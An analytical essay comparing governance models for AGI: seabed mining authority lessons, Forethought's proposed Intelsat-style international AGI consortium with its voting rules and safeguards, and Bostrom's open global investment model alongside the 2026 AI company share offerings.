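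Seabed mining may leave the Authority with no revenue to share. The metal would compete with mines on land, many of them in developing countries, and the Authority is supposed to help those countries if they suffer. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a study by independent consultants in which losses on land reached $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority could earn that year. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. These are modelled figures from a group that wants a slower approach, and different assumptions about metal prices could change them substantially. But if they are roughly right, full compensation would use up the whole benefit fund. Designers of AI royalties should probably estimate who would lose money before they promise anyone a dividend.

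The Authority has not yet distributed any proceeds from mining because no mining has taken place. Contractors have given training places to developing countries and survey data to the Authority.

### Rules still unfinished in 2026

Under the 1994 agreement, once even a single state gives notice that it intends to apply for an exploitation contract, the Council has two years to finish the rules. Nauru gave notice in 2021 (IISD, *Amid Concerns over Exploitation, ISA Forges Ahead with Deep-sea Mining Rules*), and the Council missed the deadline.

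According to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*, Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, later aimed to finish the rules by the end of 2026, partly in reaction to American plans. The Council worked through the International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) in March and a revision in July, but did not settle the royalty or how to share the benefits. It meets next in March 2027. By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

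There is a reasonable case for delay, since scientists know little about the ecosystems that mining would destroy. But many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of rules.

### An American licence instead

The United States has its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets American citizens and companies apply to mine the international seabed. Congress meant it as a stopgap until a treaty was ready, and it was little used for decades. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under it. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, began to let applicants seek approval for exploration and commercial mining in a single application, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive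 Order* (2026).

The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, part of which NORI and TOML already hold under contracts with the Authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences. In total, the applications made outside the treaty cover about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise. The United States would have no duty to pass the proceeds to the Authority.

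NOAA has certified the company's exploration application, a step before a licence, and conservation groups sued over this in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company expected a decision on both the licence and the mining permit by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported. That may be optimistic. An industry commentator, van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, quotes a NOAA official who promised the first mining permit only within twelve months. (The leases that Washington sold off American Samoa in November are a separate matter, because they lie in American waters, where the Authority has no say.)

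The Authority's response has been slow. In January 2026 the secretary-general asked all 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations. All said no, and NORI and TOML called the inquiry unlawful and took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. It was the Chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the companies the information they needed to answer. Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, though several members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

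Greenpeace said that the data NORI gathered under its contract had helped its American sister company apply for an American permit, and that the Authority's contracts keep competitors out of the same area. If this is right, the Authority is protecting the site for a company that may mine it under another regulator. The Authority could threaten to cancel the contracts, but that threat weakens as the sister company gets closer to receiving its permit.

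### Concessions without a member

The 1994 agreement suggests that offering a reluctant power better terms may not bring it into an AI consortium. Developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer and a publicly funded Enterprise, largely to satisfy the industrial states. Most of those states then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved American membership. In July 2026 Italy won a seat on the Council on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined. The drafters could have made some of the concessions conditional on American ratification, and an AI treaty should probably make some of its concessions conditional on ratification by the state they are meant to attract.

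For three decades, the United States' absence from the licensing authority seemed to do little harm. This was weak evidence that the authority could restrain an outsider, because mining was not attractive enough for anyone to test it. Outsiders would test a similar system for AI immediately.

Members still have some leverage, since they can refuse to recognise an American company's title to the metal, keep it out of their refineries and markets, and forbid their own citizens to take part. Legal 500 warns companies about the risks they face under other countries' domestic laws. These measures would hurt a company that needed foreign ships or buyers much more than one that could do everything in the United States. In July the Assembly could not even agree to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on members' obligations, and postponed the matter to 2027.

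China argues that finishing the rules is the best response to unilateral mining. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition told Grist that finished rules would not bring the "unilateral actors" back. She is probably right about a company whose American permit is nearly ready, but clear rules might still keep others from following it.

### Where seabed minerals differ from AI

The Authority can grant companies a recognised right to mine a particular place, which they otherwise lack. AI companies already own their models, so a licensing authority would need some other leverage over them, such as control of compute or access to its members' markets. The seabed agreement also took shape before a mining industry existed, when companies had relatively little to lose.

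Metal is also easier to tax than AI. An inspector can weigh the ore, test its quality and look up the price. An AI system's value may show up as subscription revenue, as cheaper customer service in another company, or as a discovery that nobody sells for years. A company could also report its income wherever the royalty is lowest.

Nodules also stay on the seabed however long governments take to agree. The Authority issued its first exploration rules in 2000 and had not finished the mining rules 26 years later. At that pace, AI systems would become obsolete long before an AI authority finished drafting the first licence meant to cover them.

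## The proposal to build AGI through a body like Intelsat

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published "Intelsat for AGI", a plan he and his colleagues at Forethought designed for an international project to build AGI. It includes a draft treaty in plain English. A group of democracies would own the project, hire companies to build the systems and restrict frontier training elsewhere. MacAskill and his colleagues assume that the project, unlike the seabed authority, could not manage without the United States, so they give it just over half of the ownership and the votes. MacAskill doesn't currently plan to take the proposal further and is sure that many of the details are wrong, but a concrete draft is easier to criticise than a general call for cooperation.

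The central idea of the proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, and companies would build the AGI under contract. By contrast, MAGIC, the consortium that Miotti and Wasil recommend in *Taking control* (2023), would have its own laboratory.

### Who would own the project

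The body would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply. MacAskill would like the allies to agree on a common position before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did in 1964. Other governments could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules.

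MacAskill would not make Taiwan a founder, despite its importance as a chip maker, because he thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Taiwan might get equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip factories.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
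|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the consortium had to raise that much, and the investors also covered the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about $578 billion and the eight allies about $167 billion in total.

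Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, and companies would have none. The draft does not divide the allies' 15 per cent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent, too little for a seat, even though it would be a founder.

The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. That committee could become very important, because a country that preferred the temporary terms would have a reason to argue that the systems were not yet AGI.

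### What companies would do, and what they would give up

The consortium would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own whatever they built for it. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would put the project well ahead of its competitors and make companies want the contract.

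Companies and individuals could also buy equity and receive a share of the profits, but they could not vote. An AI developer would therefore not have the conflict of interest that Comsat had as both manager and voter. However, its engineers would still understand the models much better than the governors who were supposed to supervise them.

The project also needs the companies' researchers. MacAskill thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a purely American government project, but might join an international one and accept strict security. Researchers from allied countries might also be more willing to help if their own governments had a say.

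The plan's outline has members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text would allow some. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform) if the consortium approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research in a meaningful way. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this limit in about 290 days. The consortium could change the limit as training methods improved.

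In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a narrower ban. He considers AI research the most worrying thing for AI to automate, because progress could then become extremely fast. He therefore proposes that the monopoly cover only training runs that exceed the limit and are meant for automating AI research or chip design, or for other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other firms could still build and sell systems for uses such as cancer screening or forecasting, and governments could subsidise the most useful ones.

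Companies might have to get permission for each large training run, or the law might prohibit dangerous capabilities without requiring permission. MacAskill considers the first approach more restrictive and the second riskier. Large runs are so expensive that inspectors would have only a few companies to watch. They could audit a model at intervals during training, and some could work inside the company. Penalties could include prison or a ban on further training.

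He compares this to the law on financial fraud, which works without a precise list of every fraudulent act. The comparison is helpful but probably too optimistic. A model that is good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at programming AI experiments too, so the ban could shut companies out of much of the market they hoped to keep. Outsiders might also retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work, a problem MacAskill acknowledges.

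### Two votes

Ordinary decisions by the board would need a simple majority, and the other members together could have at most 48 per cent of the votes. The United States could therefore approve or block a larger training run, for example, even if everyone else on the board disagreed.

Starting or pausing a run seems to be an ordinary decision, since the draft doesn't list it as a major one. The run would still have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The major decisions include choosing the developer, limiting whom the AI can be loyal to, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a would-be member, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

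A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree, but the voting article in his draft treaty omits this condition.

Suppose the board votes on deploying a new model. Each ally holds 1.875 per cent of the equity, other countries have bought 13 per cent and companies 10 per cent, and the reserved tenth carries no votes. The draft does not specify whether the United States needs two-thirds of all the equity (66.7 points) or only two-thirds of the voting equity (53.3 of 80 points).

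| In favour | Points | Two-thirds of all equity | Two-thirds of voting equity | Six of nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 53.9 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The Five Eyes | 59.5 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| United States and any five allies | 61.4 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| United States and the later member countries | 65.0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
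| All nine founders | 67.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States, five allies and the later member countries | 74.4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 28.0 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The United States alone can block deployment under any of these rules. The founders' condition puts a real check on American power because it lets any four allies block deployment too. Even the Five Eyes would need one of the chip-making countries to join them to approve it.

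Without that condition, only voting equity would count, and the United States would need the support of just one ally, or of none before later members joined. The founders would have 67 voting points, 52 of them American, so the United States would have 78 per cent of the vote and could deploy a model or amend the treaty alone. It would keep at least two-thirds of the vote until other countries had bought more than 11 points, and sales to companies would not reduce its share. A final treaty would therefore need the founders' condition or a cap on one country's votes, like the 40 per cent cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973.

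Even with the condition, the allies couldn't use a vote to punish the United States for breaking the treaty, because enforcement is a major decision, which the United States could block.

### Guarding the chips and the weights

The plan also gives the allies physical safeguards. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over after creating AGI. The switches would also let a panicking leader, or a hacker who had broken into one government's systems, shut the project down.

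MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse. Forethought offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. An ally with 2 per cent of the chips could destroy them in protest, but this would not stop the project. Even if the allies together owned half the chips and destroyed that half, the United States would still have the rest.

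Destroying chips would also do little good if somebody had already copied the weights. The plan would encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and distribute the parts so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which can split a key into nine pieces so that any six will reconstruct it.

The method is easiest to understand with a threshold of two. Imagine a straight line on a graph, where the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each person receives one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person learns nothing about the secret, but two people can draw the line and read it off. For a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve of the form *y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵, where *s* is the secret. Six points determine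 the curve, and five reveal nothing about *s*. (Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

This would protect a stored model well. But operators normally have to load usable weights onto chips to run the model, and many of those chips would be in the United States. Anyone who controlled the chips might then be able to copy the weights without asking the other founders again.

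### What countries outside would receive

A country could stay out and still be "in good standing" if it verifiably did no unapproved training above the limit and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models through an API, and permission to trade in products developed by AI. The consortium would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and to give the country a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with members.

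The profits would come from the reserved tenth of the equity, with half split equally between countries and half by population. Suppose that 150 countries with six billion people qualify and the consortium makes $100 billion in profit a year. Each country gets $33 million from the equal half. A country of 60 million people gets another $50 million by population, for a total of $83 million, or about $1.40 per person. A country of 10,000 people gets more than $3,300 per person, nearly all of it from the equal half. The United States gets $52 billion. Profits from AGI could be far larger, but they would have to reach $10 trillion a year for each person in the country of 60 million to get about $140.

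These payments would be safer than State E's in the invented consortium, because removing a country's good standing would presumably take a two-thirds vote. But if countries also needed a two-thirds vote to gain good standing, the United States could block any of them.

Non-members would also be unable to buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, or anything better. They would get money and access but have little chance of building a strong AI industry of their own. The promise to respect their sovereignty is harder to assess because the consortium might become powerful enough to break it without consequences. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments after one member had gained a decisive advantage.

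### The case for a temporary monopoly

MacAskill thinks most of the gain would come from the project having a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, and from making it harder for leaders of the front-running country to establish a dictatorship.

The first argument depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and so improve very quickly. If two developers were a month apart when it began, neither could stop for long to investigate a worrying test result without risking its position. A developer with no close rival could pause for several months. MacAskill considers those months especially valuable because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research. He would even accept larger training runs bringing AGI sooner if its developers had more power to pause and resume development. A monopolist could also hold back the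 most dangerous uses and more easily keep the weights secure.

His colleagues were less convinced. Their best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they called very uncertain, was that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to appear responsible, and regulation can limit the pressure on them to rush. A monopolist has less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, which would leave the rest of the world weaker in comparison.

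A monopoly also wouldn't guarantee a pause, though it would make one possible. Under the voting rules, the United States could decide alone whether to pause. If its politicians had promoted the project to voters as a way to beat China, they might find it very hard to stop.

MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the proposal, according to Forethought. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because having time to pause matters less if progress is slower and companies are already making their systems safe.

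### The case for several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the argument about dictatorship in more detail. Whoever controlled the first AGI project would probably decide what its systems obeyed. If those systems quickly led to much more powerful ones, the project might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building rival systems, and its board would in effect become a world government. This is speculative, and it would require progress to be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. But if it happened, it would matter a great deal whether one person controlled the board.

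If several governments had some real power over the project, they could oppose a member government that was becoming authoritarian. The note argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a body representing the whole world, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a system representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more.

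Valuing representation by orders of magnitude is debatable, and it adds little to the case for this plan. The nine founders have about 760 million people and the United States has about 340 million, so adding the eight allies increases the population represented by only about a third of an order of magnitude. Most of the plan's value must therefore come from making autocracy less likely, which depends heavily on whether the allies could stop an American government that wanted to misuse the project.

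The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. The survey is weak evidence about how those countries' governments would behave on a board, but it gives some reason to worry about a worldwide system of one vote per person.

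Votes would be weighted, and the weights would be fixed. Weighting keeps small countries from having far more power per person than large ones. Fixing the weights stops a country from gaining power by creating huge numbers of new citizens, including digital ones, though the weights could become very disproportionate over time.

### Against an American, private or UN project

A project run by the United States alone could have much the same monopoly over American companies. The case for including allies therefore depends on how well they could check American power, and on how much the members might extend their lead by pooling money, talent and chips. A larger lead might also reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or that incompetent management could let AI systems escape human control. Including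 allies is probably worth those risks if their votes and safeguards would work in a crisis, but not if the United States could easily override them.

The consortium's advantage over regulated private firms is less clear. It might reduce racing between developers and protect the model weights better, but it would merge several firms and the government that regulates them, which are otherwise separate centres of power. Tighter links with the US government would concentrate power further, because a single president leads it. There would also be fewer independent experts able to notice if someone had secretly made the AI loyal to one person.

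*AGI and World Government* argues for government control on the grounds that a private AGI might obey the company's chief executive, and that the company's home government would probably seize it in a hurry if it became powerful enough. That seems plausible, but a government could prepare for such an emergency without merging the companies now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead proposes keeping development in companies and opening their shares to investors around the world.

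A UN-led project would be more legitimate, and China would be more likely to take part. MacAskill prefers the smaller group because it is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and could not stall in the Security Council. He admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only realistic way to get any meaningful international control.

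### Why Washington would give anything up

The United States leads in AI and might see no reason to accept even a few allied vetoes. MacAskill's main answer is that it would give up little and gain a monopoly it mostly controlled. Allies would share the cost and provide researchers. They could also give the project priority for advanced chips, encourage ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to expand production, and agree not to supply countries outside the arrangement.

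Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system together, as European countries did with Airbus. In an extreme case, some states might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks countries would behave very differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

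Allied governments would probably make these threats only when AGI looked close, and by then the United States might already have enough chips to finish without their help. The threats would be more useful earlier, but fewer leaders would believe they were necessary then. Sharing costs is a better argument at that stage, though a country that paid $578 billion might reasonably ask why four smaller investors should be able to block the result.

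### Leaks and delays

Limiting later members' access to the technology would reduce the risk of leaks, and members could share profits and services without sharing the model weights.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it sooner. A very large project could have as many weak points as several smaller ones. The Forethought plan would spread its data centres across countries as a check on the United States, and each site would have to withstand attacks by foreign states. Even if the governments agreed to cooperate, American export controls could make it hard to share technology that has military uses. Intelsat had similar trouble obtaining technical information about military satellites.

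The United States could decide most ordinary business immediately, but major decisions could take much longer. Waiting to deploy a model may do little harm, but waiting to enforce the treaty against a member training a dangerous one could be disastrous. The AGI draft has nothing like Intelsat's sixty-day rule for breaking a deadlock, and it probably needs one that applies to enforcement but not to deployment.

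### China outside the project

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later and buy equity, but even if it bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the nine founders could still reach a two-thirds majority without it. It would also have to ask an American-led body for permission to train its largest models. China has its own frontier developers, so it seems to have little reason to agree to these terms.

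If China stayed out and kept building, it would lose access to members' frontier chips and AI products. That might slow China down, but it might also make it more determined to build everything itself. Forethought warns that a merged Western project could lead China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan.

The most serious weakness in the argument from monopoly is that China could still compete. If the consortium were nine months ahead of China, it could pause for at most nine months before China caught up, and for much less if China stole the weights. MacAskill hopes that outsiders would have less reason to race if they shared in the profits and could use many advanced systems. The narrower ban on training would also help, because China could build many useful systems without breaking the rules. But he also lists the ability to deny chips to countries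 such as China as a benefit for the United States, and China would have good reason to see the consortium as an alliance against it.

The consortium would therefore probably still need a separate agreement with China about when both sides would pause. The allies together might be able to offer China more for one than the United States could alone, but they would first have to convince China that they meant to pause too.

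## Bostrom's proposal of open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes starting with existing companies, whereas Forethought's plan cannot begin until nine governments sign a treaty. One or more of these companies would build AGI under a government's rules, and people, funds and states anywhere in the world could buy their shares.

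Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly an ideal that the status quo imperfectly resembles. He isn't strongly committed to it, but thinks people should be able to compare it with more radical plans. He means it mainly for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), after which he expects governance may need much deeper changes. Someone who accepted the argument would want to open AI companies to more investors and would resist plans to nationalise them.

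### The five elements

The model starts with a company listing on a stock exchange and spreading its first shares as widely as it can. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, could buy them. Rival powers could too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom would also like charities that aim to benefit all of humanity to hold a significant part of the company.

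Investors would need protection against expropriation, in which a government seizes a company's property, or most of its value, without fair payment. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise harder to break, the company could hold some of its intellectual property abroad and put data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also use cryptographic keys to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the centres would shut down if six or more countries withheld their messages.

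Corporate governance would be stronger than at an ordinary large company. The board would meet more often and have its own means of internal oversight. The company could also become a public benefit corporation, whose directors have more freedom to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit.

The host government would set safety standards and could block a product or halt work on more advanced models. If AI improved too quickly for ordinary rule-making, officials might work inside the company or meet its leaders regularly. At the extreme, the company and the government could form a public-private partnership.

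States could then add international agreements, such as common safety standards or arms control, where feasible. They might reserve the shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Only these agreements in the model would put a company under international oversight, and the model can operate without them. Until states reached an agreement, a foreign government could regulate AI products on its own territory, vote any shares it owned and lobby the host government.

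### One company or several

Bostrom calls open global investment OGI-1 when there is a single lead company and OGI-N when there are several. US-OGI-1 is the version with one company based in the United States. Under OGI-1, governments might subsidise the chosen company, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. Under OGI-N, governments would do none of this, and the result would look much like today's industry.

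Bostrom does not favor either a single company or several. This makes the proposal flexible, but its benefits are hard to assess because they depend so much on that choice. A single company with a long lead would have the same freedom to pause as Forethought's consortium. With several companies, prices would probably be lower, and an investor who could not tell which would win could buy shares in all of them.

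Neither version is strictly a consortium, since shareholders would own each company directly. The model is still a serious alternative to one, because foreigners could get a share of the profits and some votes without the need for a new institution.

### What a tenfold rise would pay

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion when it lists, then rises tenfold in value without issuing new shares. A rich country of 5 million people bought 2 per cent of the company through its large sovereign fund. A poorer country of 50 million could spare $100 million from its small pension system.

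| Investor | Paid | Worth after the rise | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sovereign fund, 5 million people | $20bn | $200bn | $36,000 |
| Small pension system, 50 million people | $100m | $1bn | $18 |
| Person with no savings | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both funds made the same percentage return, but the rich country gained 2,000 times as much per person. The $18 average is also misleading. If only a tenth of the poorer country's people belonged to the pension system, those members would gain $180 each and everyone else nothing.

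Each share would probably gain less value than the company as a whole, because AI companies keep issuing new shares to raise money. If the company had issued a quarter more shares during a tenfold rise in its value, each original share would be worth eight times its first price instead of ten.

The host country would benefit from taxing the company even if it never bought a share. If the company made a taxable profit of $400 billion a year and paid the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, the United States would collect $84 billion. Bostrom accepts that this is a reason for other countries to prefer a body like Intelsat, in which American tax would not reduce their share of the profits.

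A person with no savings might gain indirectly, through cheaper products, tax-funded public services, foreign aid or charities that own shares. Bostrom also considers a future so rich that very little generosity would provide for everyone. He calculates that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. He does not rely on this, since such wealth may never arrive and the people who controlled it might be less generous than they are now. A poor country deciding today whether to trust the arrangement would probably want more definite benefits.

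### How equal is equal enough

Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92. For the government project, he assumes that all Americans would have equal stakes and nobody else would have any. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

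Open investment therefore comes out slightly more equal, even on an assumption that favors the government project. But much of the advantage comes from comparing it with a project owned by only one country. If the 760 million citizens of Forethought's nine founding countries had equal stakes in a joint project, it would score about 0.91, roughly the same as open investment. Shares in a young AI company are also probably more concentrated than shares in general, because its founders and early investors still own much of it.

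### Why rely on company law

Bostrom argues that property rights and company law may prove more reliable in a crisis than a new governance scheme designed for AGI. Courts, investors and officials already know how shares work, and many powerful people would lose money if those rules broke down. An international AGI body would have untested rules and might face its hardest decisions within a few years of its founding.

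He also thinks that wide ownership would strengthen the rules. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy families in many countries owned part of an AGI company, they would have a financial reason to oppose its seizure. Oil and mining companies do something similar in countries with weak courts by inviting prominent local families to invest alongside them.

This argument is strongest if AGI is close, because a plan that begins with a treaty does little until governments agree on one. The seabed authority had still not finished its mining rules after more than two decades, and Intelsat's members needed two years to renegotiate an existing treaty. A company can sell shares much sooner, and governments could add a treaty later.

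But company law's track record comes mostly from companies that could not threaten the state. Bostrom admits that AGI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than arms makers, which protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment while it made enormous profits.

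### Against the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat models

Bostrom compares his model with the three precedents that other proposals use most often.

| Model | Who owns it | Who pays | Drawbacks Bostrom sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Excludes 95.8% of the world's people if the government is American; may concentrate power |
| CERN | Several governments | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up; secrets are hard to keep with staff from many countries |
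| Intelsat | Governments and the bodies they name | Members | Needs a treaty and a lot of public money; AI companies get only contract work |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Mostly private investors and existing funds | The host country gets most of the tax; some may see a company as less legitimate |

Bostrom also argues that under his model, the company and its government could each block a project the other wanted, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's agreement. Having two vetoes is an advantage, particularly against a leader who wanted to misuse AGI, but the government's veto works only if officials know what the company is doing and have the legal power to stop it. A company that depends on government contracts may also find it hard to refuse.

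None of the four models stops other countries or companies from building AGI. A worldwide monopoly would require a separate agreement to shut down competing projects. Bostrom thinks that if states were ever willing to sign such an agreement for a new CERN, they might also accept a single American company in which they could invest. He concedes that China might close its own projects for a joint intergovernmental body but not for an American company. This seems very likely, and it is the best reason to prefer something like CERN or Intelsat if a worldwide agreement ever becomes possible.

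### The share offerings of 2026

When Bostrom wrote his paper in June 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private. Investors could buy into AI development through Alphabet and Meta, which were publicly listed, but a few shareholders still controlled each company. He expected the leading companies to need hundreds of billions of dollars, which private investors might eventually be unable to supply.

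SpaceX, which also develops the Grok AI models, listed its shares in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at first, and $85.7 billion in total after its banks used their option to sell more shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering on record. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reported that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. A private sale to chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion. Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, so it needed more money than its earlier investors had supplied.

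The offering also supports the claim that companies can move quickly. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and its shares were trading 24 days later, though it must have started preparing well before that. OpenAI may explore a listing as early as 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

### Gains follow wealth

The most obvious objection is that people who already have money would get most of the gains, as the table of investors shows. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives would give the world's poor even less, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Buying shares for others would work only if those institutions had money to spare and passed on the gains. A person with no savings would benefit more from a payment that didn't depend on investment, such as one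 from a company's public benefit fund.

Anthropic opened its offering to small investors in the United States and 14 other countries, according to Infobae's *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países* (2026). The other 14 were Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and nine countries in Europe's single market. All 15 are rich, and together they have only about a tenth of the world's people. Some brokers also set conditions. Fidelity reportedly required customers to have at least $25,000 in eligible assets.

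Anthropic considered setting aside 15 to 20 per cent of the offering for small investors, the same proportion that SpaceX had reportedly wanted. Those shares would have been worth $12 billion to $16 billion, or little more than 1 per cent of the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares* explains that the company and its banks decide who gets shares at the offer price, and that most usually go to large institutions. Before trading began, some investors who expected large allocations were offering to sell part of them for a fee of 3 to 5 per cent.

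Investors who had to wait for public trading paid about a third more than those who got the offer price. The shares opened at $111.50, so somebody who had received $1,000 worth at the offer price could have sold them for about $1,340 that morning.

Now that the shares trade on an exchange, more people can buy them, including people outside the 15 countries if their brokers offer American shares. Pension and index funds will probably spread ownership further. The changes in 2026 were therefore a real step towards Bostrom's model, although the people they reached first were mostly those who least needed help.

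Some critics object more strongly to how much the model would reward founders and early investors, whom they blame for making an AI catastrophe more likely. At the offer price, each of Anthropic's seven founders was worth about $20 billion. A defender can answer that founders and early investors worked and invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily without confiscating them.

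People without shares would also bear some of the risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an AI catastrophe could do more damage than the company could insure against, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even if shares were sold more widely, shareholders could normally lose no more than they paid for them, so the victims or their governments would have to pay for any damage that the company and its insurers could not cover.

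### Shares with little control

Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, but he allows for classes of shares with unequal voting rights. In his illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. If 90 of every 100 shares were Class A, nine Class B and one Class C, Class C holders would have 85 per cent of the votes. Class A holders would receive 90 per cent of the profit but have less than 8 per cent of the votes.

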